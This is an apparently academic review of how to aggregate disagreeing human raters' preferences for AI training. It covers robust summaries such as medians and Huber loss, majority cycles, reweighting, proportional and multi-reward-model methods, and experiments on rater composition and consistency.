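A summary's breakdown point is the smallest share of raters who could move it arbitrarily far by choosing their positions. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, distinguish adding raters to a pool from replacing existing ones. One rater added to a pool of n can move the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/(n + 1). The ordinary median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for any summary that shifts by the same amount as the pool when all raters shift together.

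| Summary | Breakdown point in a large pool |
|---|---|
| Mean | Close to 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 |
| Geometric median | 1/2 |
| Half-space median, symmetric pool, raters added | 1/3 in two or more dimensions |
| Half-space median, symmetric pool, raters replaced | 1/3 in two dimensions, 1/4 in three or more |
| Half-space median, worst pool in k dimensions | 1/(k + 1) |

"Symmetric" here means that the pool has a total median.

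The geometric median reaches one half because each rater pulls on it with equal strength. Far from the original pool, the original raters all pull back in almost the same direction, so their combined pull prevails if they outnumber the newcomers. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) confirms the limit of one half for large pools but disputes a 1991 formula for the exact value in finite pools. For the geometric median, the dispute concerns pools of even size.

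The half-space median does worse, even though it is the best of these summaries at limiting the size of the majority that can overrule it. Suppose a pool has a total median, and newcomers who make up a third of the enlarged pool all take one distant position. That position has a depth of one third. A hyperplane through any other position and the old total median has about half the original raters, or a third of the enlarged pool, on the side without the newcomers, so no position is deeper than the newcomers' own.

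In Zhu and colleagues' example for one quarter, four equal camps sit at the corners of a square, disagreeing on two criteria and agreeing on a third. Replacing one camp with raters who hold an extreme position on the third criterion turns the square into a tetrahedron. Every point in the tetrahedron has a depth of one quarter, so the half-space medians now extend to the new raters' position.

The number of criteria matters more in small pools. For 1,000 raters in general position with nine free dimensions, Liu and colleagues' bounds put the number of newcomers needed to move the half-space median arbitrarily far between 112 and 497. Zhu and colleagues can raise the median's breakdown point back to one half by first replacing the observed pool with the nearest distribution that has a total median, but this helps only if the real pool has one too.

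Breakdown points are more useful for ideal points such as length, which has no natural maximum, than for weights. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary of bounded grades cannot grow without limit, though they still use the breakdown point to compare sensitivity to extreme grades. If weights lie between 0 and 1, newcomers who make up 10% of the pool can move the mean weight on caution by at most 0.1. Two raters in a hundred can move the median from 0.2 to 0.8, even though its breakdown point is one half.

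### Outliers and minorities

A median can't be used to distinguish a sincere minority from careless or fraudulent raters. If 60% of the pool gives caution 0.2, the median is 0.2 whether the other 40% give it 0.3 or 1.0. The median would also be 0.2 if the minority were 1% or 49% of the pool.

A summary that represents a minority in proportion to how much it differs from everyone else has to move further as the minority moves further away. Any group of the same size can then move the summary arbitrarily far, so no single point can respond to a 20% minority in this way and also have a breakdown point above 20%. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, so the developer needs evidence other than the raters' positions, such as whether raters contradict themselves when they see the same pair twice.

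One compromise is to let a rater's pull grow with distance up to a limit λ and then stay constant. Aubin and colleagues list the corresponding penalty, Huber's loss, among the ways to build a voting rule. If λ is 0.3 in the two-camp pool, the summary moves smoothly from 0.488 to 0.512 as the cautious camp grows from 49% to 51%. When that camp is 10% of the pool, the summary is 0.233 and the mean is 0.26. Moving those raters from 0.8 to 1.0 raises the mean to 0.28 but leaves the summary at 0.233. The breakdown point is still one half, by the same argument as for the geometric median.

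The drawback is that the summary matches fewer of the raters' votes than it could. With a 90% camp at 0.2 and the summary at 0.233, that whole camp disagrees with the summary on any comparison that divides raters at a point between those two values. The developer also has to choose λ. At λ = 0.1, the summary jumps from about 0.30 to 0.70 as the cautious camp passes 50%, which is nearly as abrupt as the median's jump.

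### When new raters change the winner

If a developer takes medians of scores instead of weights, a new rater can cause the response they prefer to lose. Aubin and colleagues give an example of this kind, here with one value filled in.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 |

With only the first two raters, the medians are 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B, so B wins. Adding a third rater, who slightly prefers B, changes the medians to 0.5 and 0.1, so A wins. B has the higher mean score in both cases. Aubin and colleagues find the reversal acceptable because a score of 0.1 shows hardly any support for B.

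When a developer merges two rater pools whose medians both favour B, the median of the merged pool can favour A. This cannot happen with means, or with a majority vote between two responses, because two majorities for B add up to a majority for B in the merged pool.

However, new raters can create a majority cycle. For example, suppose a pool of specialists compares the earlier responses R0, R1 and R2, and 51 of them care only about helpfulness, 25 only about caution and 24 only about brevity. The helpfulness raters are decisive. If three more caution raters join, the helpfulness raters make up only 51 of 103, so they lose their majority and a cycle appears.

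| Vote | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R1 against R0 | 76 to 24 | 79 to 24 |
| R0 against R2 | 75 to 25 | 75 to 28 |
| R1 against R2 | 51 to 49 | 51 to 52 |

Only the last result changes, but this creates a cycle in which R2 beats R1, R1 beats R0 and R0 beats R2. No rater is decisive any more. If the three newcomers leave, the cycle disappears. With these three responses, a cycle exists exactly when each of the three groups has less than half the pool.

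When the newcomers join, the mean weight on helpfulness falls from 0.51 to 0.495, and the coordinate-wise median falls from full weight on helpfulness to no weight on anything. The geometric median keeps all its weight on helpfulness. If the other two groups are equal in size, it stays there until the helpfulness raters fall to about 46% of the pool, so it can give full weight to one group's preference even when that group is less than half the pool.

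### Reweighting raters to a target population

Raters often differ from the people the model will serve. The standard survey remedy is to weight each rater by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. The developer then uses the weighted mean, or the weighted median, which has half the total weight on each side.

Suppose half of a model's users are over 50, but only 100 of its 1,000 raters are. Reweighting the raters to match the users gives each older rater a weight of 5 and each younger one about 0.56. If 80% of the older raters and 30% of the younger ones put 0.8 on caution, and everyone else puts 0.2, the weights raise the cautious share from 35% to 55%. The mean rises from 0.41 to 0.53 and the median from 0.2 to 0.8.

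Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. A common approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted raters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 360 instead of 1,000. It also concentrates influence. The 100 older raters now hold half the total weight, so they could control the median, which would previously have taken about 500 raters.

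The method also assumes that the older raters in the pool resemble older users, and that age is the characteristic that matters. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of raters' disagreement, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Finer groups might explain more of the disagreement, but each would contain fewer raters.

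Even with perfect weights, the developer still has to choose which population the ratings should represent. The majority view may differ between current users, the general public and the people affected by a model's answers.

### Letting the answers follow group shares

Reweighting still produces one summary, and a reweighted median can still jump. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the model give each answer in proportion to the number of raters who want it. The paper points out that with two responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, both standard training and Nash learning always give the response with 51% support. A small change in the pool can switch them entirely to the other response.

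The simplest proportional rule is to pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite response. Pairwise votes don't contain enough information to do this, because pools with different favourites can produce identical vote shares. But they do set a limit. If only 30% of raters prefer a response to some rival, at most 30% can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues call the lowest such share u and give each response a probability of

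u / (the sum of u over all responses).

For the 100 specialists above, u is 0.51 for R1, 0.25 for R2 and 0.24 for R0, which exactly match the groups' shares. When the three caution raters join and create a cycle, these probabilities move only to about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23.

The probabilities can match the groups' shares of the rater pool less closely. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, M, B and half rank them B, M, A. Each response has a u of 0.5, so each gets a probability of one third, including M, which no rater ranks first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/n of its proportional share in all pools, where n is the number of responses. With 20 responses, that limit is a tenth of the group's proportional share.

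This approach eases the conflict between limiting outliers' influence and representing minorities. If 10% of raters want an extreme response that everyone else ranks last, it gets at most 10% of the probability, however extreme it is. The drawback is that some users will receive that response. A developer would probably want to rule out harmful responses before matching the probabilities of the rest to the raters' preferences.

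Proportionality is also incompatible with following a decisive rater. If 51% of raters favour A and 49% favour B, the decisive rater always picks A, while a proportional rule must sometimes pick B. Kim and colleagues offer a rule between the two that makes each response's probability proportional to u · e^(cu). A's probability is 51% at c = 0, 56% at c = 10 and 88% at c = 100. As c grows, the rule approaches always picking the response with the highest u.

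The test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its measure of proportionality was the lowest ratio of any film's probability to the share of people who ranked that film first.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional, c = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality lowered the win rate by about 18 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model, against 86% for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The proportional version's lowest ratio was only 0.09, though direct preference optimisation's was 0. The differences were much smaller on a set of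 general instructions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences. Kim and colleagues say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

### A set of reward models

Halpern and colleagues preserve the split of opinion by training several weighted reward models. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first response equals the fraction of raters who prefer it. In the two-camp pool, two reward models with weights of 49% and 51% would be pairwise calibrated, and if the camps swapped sizes, each weight would change by only two percentage points.

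One reward model per rater would be perfectly calibrated but impractical, and a much smaller set can be nearly as well calibrated. If k raters are drawn at random and a share p of the pool prefers the first response, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 reward models therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most about ten percentage points, however large the pool is. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

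Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model on the vote shares, train each later one on the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each addition. They tried this on four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter model. On new prompts, sets of only two to four reward models often had a lower error than any single model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six. This comparison treats a single reward model as predicting that 100% of raters share its preference. Comparing the sets with the probabilities from one Bradley–Terry model would have been a harder test.

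Another theorem shows that a developer can drop outlying reward models, meaning those that disagree with raters far more than the best one does, without losing too much calibration. The guarantee is weak when raters are divided. If even the best reward model disagrees with a random rater a quarter of the time, the theorem still allows outliers to hold about half the total weight.

The method needs several raters for each pair, and the developer must keep their vote shares instead of reducing them to a majority label. Training time grows with the number of reward models, and each one needs its own fine-tuned language model. The developer must then decide whether to show users several answers, let them choose a model, or draw one at random. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of these. Even if the set of reward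 models matches the split on every pair, it may not match the share of raters who would pick each response as the best of ten.

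## What experiments with different rater pools found

Changing the raters, or the rule for combining their judgements, usually changes the resulting model. Since 2022, researchers have measured how much, using comments, prompts and model responses that real people rated. Some studies changed the raters, others changed the rule, and a few changed both, which makes their results harder to interpret.

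### Juries chosen by moderators

In *Jury Learning*, an early demonstration, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let online moderators choose whose opinions a toxicity classifier should follow. The data were 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five raters from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). In 36% of cases, two raters of the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic at all.

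A standard classifier gives each comment one score. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score any comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belonged to. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by specifying traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and returns the median of the juries' mean scores.

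This verdict behaves more like a mean than a median. Suppose seven of each jury's twelve seats go to a group whose members all score a comment 0, and five go to a group whose members all score it 4. Every jury then has a mean of 1.67, and so does the median across juries. In the experiment, a score of 1 or more counted as toxic, so this comment is toxic even though seven of the twelve jurors score it 0. Taking a median across juries reduces the effect of a few badly predicted jurors but doesn't make the verdict follow the majority, though it does avoid the sudden jumps that a median of raters can make in a divided pool.

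Eighteen moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, designed juries for an imaginary platform. Gordon and colleagues analysed sixteen of the juries, excluding two whose designers had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". The juries had 2.9 times the original rater pool's share of non-white members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. On average, their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed on these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

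The experiment changed both who rated and how the system combined the ratings, so the 13.6% isn't the effect of the new juries alone. The new model was also better at predicting the average score of ten actual raters, with a typical error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts would therefore probably have changed even with the original mix of raters. Comparing the moderators' juries with one that matched the original pool would isolate the effect of composition.

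The standard classifier had an average error of 0.90 when predicting an individual rater's score. A version of the new model given only the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and the full version, which was also given information about the individual, reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about the person beyond their demographic groups. Reweighting a pool by age or gender cannot capture that part of raters' disagreement.

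Gordon and colleagues studied a classifier that judged a single quality. Later researchers fine-tuned language models on feedback about several qualities, compared rules for combining the same ratings, and checked whether each rater's own ratings were consistent.

### Feedback from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), tested the effects of raters and of rules for combining ratings separately. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings in total. According to the paper's extended version (2025), the researchers generated the responses with an uncensored model so that participants would also see biased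 and offensive ones.

Each response had about three raters. On any one quality, they gave different ratings 85% of the time, though this includes differences of a single step on the scale. Judgements of different qualities also overlapped unexpectedly. When participants rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 21% of the time.

The participants rated the qualities themselves differently, which the weight-vector model doesn't allow for. Men, for example, rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Taking the median of the weights would not settle such disagreements.

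Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). GPT-4o-mini scored the models' output, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups to test how the choice of raters affected the results.

| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference in score |
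|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small (0.01 is one percentage point). The last two may seem backwards, because conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. One possible explanation is that generous ratings leave less to correct in training.

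Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model trained on women's feedback therefore combines the ratings of women who disagreed with one another.

### Combining the same ratings in different ways

Next, Ali and colleagues kept the same raters and changed how they handled disagreement about toxicity.

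| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The changes are relative to models without fine-tuning. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting discards.

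The amount of data may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so keeping every rating could provide about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses. But averaging leaves one rating per response, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating.

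This result is weaker evidence against the kind of majority rule that a decisive rater has to match. With three raters and a five-point scale, there may be no majority, as when the ratings are 1, 2 and 4. In a vote between two responses, an odd number of raters with definite preferences always produces a majority. Less toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean better representation. If most raters preferred blunt responses, a model that matched the majority might score as more toxic.

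The rating scale mattered less than how the researchers handled disagreement. When they kept every rating, a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. They created the shorter scales from the five-point answers, and the yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

Changing the training method had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness data. In GRPO, a model generates several responses to each prompt and learns from their relative scores. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020, a gap about four times the difference between training on women's and men's feedback.

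Training on two qualities at once also made DPO less effective at reducing toxicity. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when it used only toxicity ratings, about 50% more than with the combined data. The combined data also did not significantly improve emotional awareness compared with toxicity data alone. Ali and colleagues merged the two sets of ratings without asking participants how much each quality should count, so the raters did not choose the resulting balance.

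### Ratings that may not be preferences

All these methods treat a rating as evidence of what somebody wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that feedback often doesn't reflect a genuine preference. People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges that its raters were all based in the United States and judged users' requests in English, not models' responses.

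Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged, from their own reading of each case, that 57% of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot.

PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

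They also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm:

variance of the rater's scores within that type / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts of the same type. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others.

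Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly sampled five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with samples from the whole pool, 17 prompts changed classification when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or both counts together, 28, of about 150. If it combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of judgements. Some close judgements would also change with any random half of the pool, so a random half would be a useful comparison.

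Because the consistent raters are stricter, filtering for consistency also makes the pool stricter. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average score by about 6.6 points rather than the full 13, because the whole pool's average is about midway between those of the two halves.

A developer might miss this change, because age, gender, income, politics and the other traits tested explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Filtering could leave the pool's demographic balance nearly unchanged but shift how its raters judge harm. Quality checks had also removed about 25% of recruits from Ali and colleagues' pool, for reasons such as failing attention questions or finishing too quickly. These checks don't measure opinions directly, but they could remove people with some opinions more often than others.

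The inconsistency ratio may also penalise careful raters. Suppose one person rates three privacy prompts at 80, 80 and 80, while another rates them at 10, 50 and 90 because the requests differ in severity. If their scores vary equally overall, the second person has the higher ratio, even if they would give the same answers a month later. Asking people to rate the same prompt again is a better test of stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it can still miss people who consistently use a word such as "helpful" in different senses.

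### Correcting each rater's scale

Another approach keeps all the raters but adjusts for how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models a person's score for a response as

α · r + β,

plus random error, where r is a shared reward model's score, α is how strongly the person's scores respond to r, and β is their baseline. Suppose two responses have r scores of 2 and 1. A rater with an α of 10 and a β of 50 would give them 70 and 60, while a rater with an α of 5 and a β of 70 would give them 80 and 75. The scores differ, but both raters prefer the first response.

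Estimates for people with few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moves each estimate towards the population average. The person's own estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. When the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimate and the average.

In tests on 1,394 PRISM raters, using a separate correction for each person reduced the typical error in predicted scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100 (8.6%), compared with one correction shared by everyone. The reduction was 9.7% on PluriHarms but only 0.5% on MultiPref, where raters' preferences are ordered categories instead of scores on a continuous scale. The correction needs at least five ratings per person to be useful, and it made predictions worse for 28% of the PRISM raters. The method moves people with few ratings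 closest to the average, so Raj recommends checking how it treats minority raters.

The method doesn't change who rated, and it almost never changes which response a person appears to prefer, because a higher r always means a higher predicted score as long as α is positive. The reward model therefore ranked 68.3% of PRISM pairs correctly both before and after the correction. Most of the gain came from adjusting people's baselines, which cancel out when one person compares two responses.

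Baselines matter when different people score different responses. If strict raters score A and lenient raters score B, the raw averages will unfairly favour B. But α, like the size of a rater's weights, is a doubtful measure of how much someone cares, so the correction doesn't show how much each person's preferences should count in an average.

If Raj's formula described people perfectly, apart from random error, every rater with a positive α would rank all responses in the same order, and each would be decisive. But the reward model gets nearly a third of pairs wrong. Some of those errors may come from careless answers or a weak reward model, but others probably come from people who rank the responses differently.

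### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep the same raters but give more weight to labels that seem correct. They assume that every pair of responses has one true preference, which each rater reports correctly with some probability η, the rater's reliability. If the model being trained currently assigns a probability p to the rater's choice being the true preference, the probability that the label is correct is

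w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training gives weight w to the response the rater chose and 1 − w to the other. It also sets η to the average w of the rater's labels, then repeats the process.

Suppose p is 0.2 because the model favours the response that the rater rejected. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, and training still moves towards the rater's choice. If the reliability is 0.6, w falls to 0.27, and training moves towards the rejected response. A rater who often disagrees with the model can therefore lose influence or even have their labels reversed.

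Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data include labels from 227 people. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with reference answers. With DPO training, reliability weighting raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 39.3% to 44.4% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 26.4% to 28.8%. Both conditions used labels from the same people, so the gains came from how the method combined the labels.

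Those win rates reflect the judgements of a language model, not of the 227 raters, so they don't establish that the trained models represent the raters better. The researchers also found that their method could recover known reliabilities after they added random errors to a dataset. But raters who sincerely hold a minority view could lose influence, as with Hao and Duan's accuracy-based weights, because the method has no separate category for legitimate disagreement.

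Weighting raters by reliability could push the result closer to the majority's preferences than equal weighting would. A decisive rater should score high on reliability, since they agree with the majority on every pair. But a rater who isn't decisive could also score high, by agreeing with the majority on easy comparisons and opposing it on the few that divide the pool.

### How many raters are needed

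*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) studied how many people's answers are needed to predict those of a wider population. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The questions were about everyday life, such as discussing politics at family gatherings, rather than AI responses. The researchers used answers from up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

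The experiments compared two methods. The simpler one shifts the share of people who gave each answer towards the usual distribution of answers. The other trains a neural network to use information about the individuals. For example, if a normally harsh person gives a mildly negative answer, others are likely to be more positive.

| Scale | People needed by simple averaging | People needed by the neural network for the same accuracy |
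|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 18 | About 17 |
| Five points | 18 | About 10 |

With all 11 points, the network needed about 54% fewer people. Kagrecha and colleagues created the shorter scales by grouping the 11-point answers, so the results may differ when people see only two or five options.

The network also needs training data. In the researchers' example, a developer who wants to summarise five-point opinions on 10,000 questions would otherwise collect 20 answers to each, or 200,000 in total. With a more conservative estimate of the network's advantage, 14 answers to each question would be enough, plus 20 additional answers to each of 1,000 questions for training. That is 160,000 answers, or 20% fewer. The network learns how particular people answer, so it might need retraining when raters leave the pool.

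A rating as accurate as an 18-person average can still miss the majority preference. If the pool splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 18 raters would miss the majority about a quarter of the time, and a sample of three, the average per response in Ali and colleagues' data, would miss it about 35% of the time. Samples of these sizes may be enough to train a useful model across thousands of responses, but they are too small to establish what the pool prefers on any one close question.

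### Testing for a decisive rater

None of these experiments directly tests whether a decisive rater exists. With several criteria, such a test would require estimating how much each rater cares about each one. Ali and colleagues collected ratings on five qualities, but each person rated only five responses and didn't say which they preferred overall. The ratings therefore measure how toxic or helpful people found a response, but not how they would trade one quality for another. The Habermas Machine experiment collected people's overall rankings but estimated one set of weights for everyone.

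It would be more direct to compare each rater's choices with the majority's, without estimating any weights. This requires many people to judge the same items. PluriHarms could be a starting point, because at least 90 of its 100 raters scored both prompts in each of the seven pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Gordon and colleagues' model could provide a rougher comparison, since it predicts every rater's score for every comment. But both datasets measure a single quality, so neither could show whether one person represents the majority across several criteria.

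Inconsistent answers make even this simpler test difficult. If a decisive rater made a mistake in 10% of comparisons, the chance of agreeing with the majority on 50 pairs in a row would be about 0.5%. Requiring perfect agreement would therefore reject almost every decisive rater. A better test would show raters some pairs twice to estimate how often they make mistakes, then check whether anyone's disagreements with large majorities are rare enough for mistakes to explain them.
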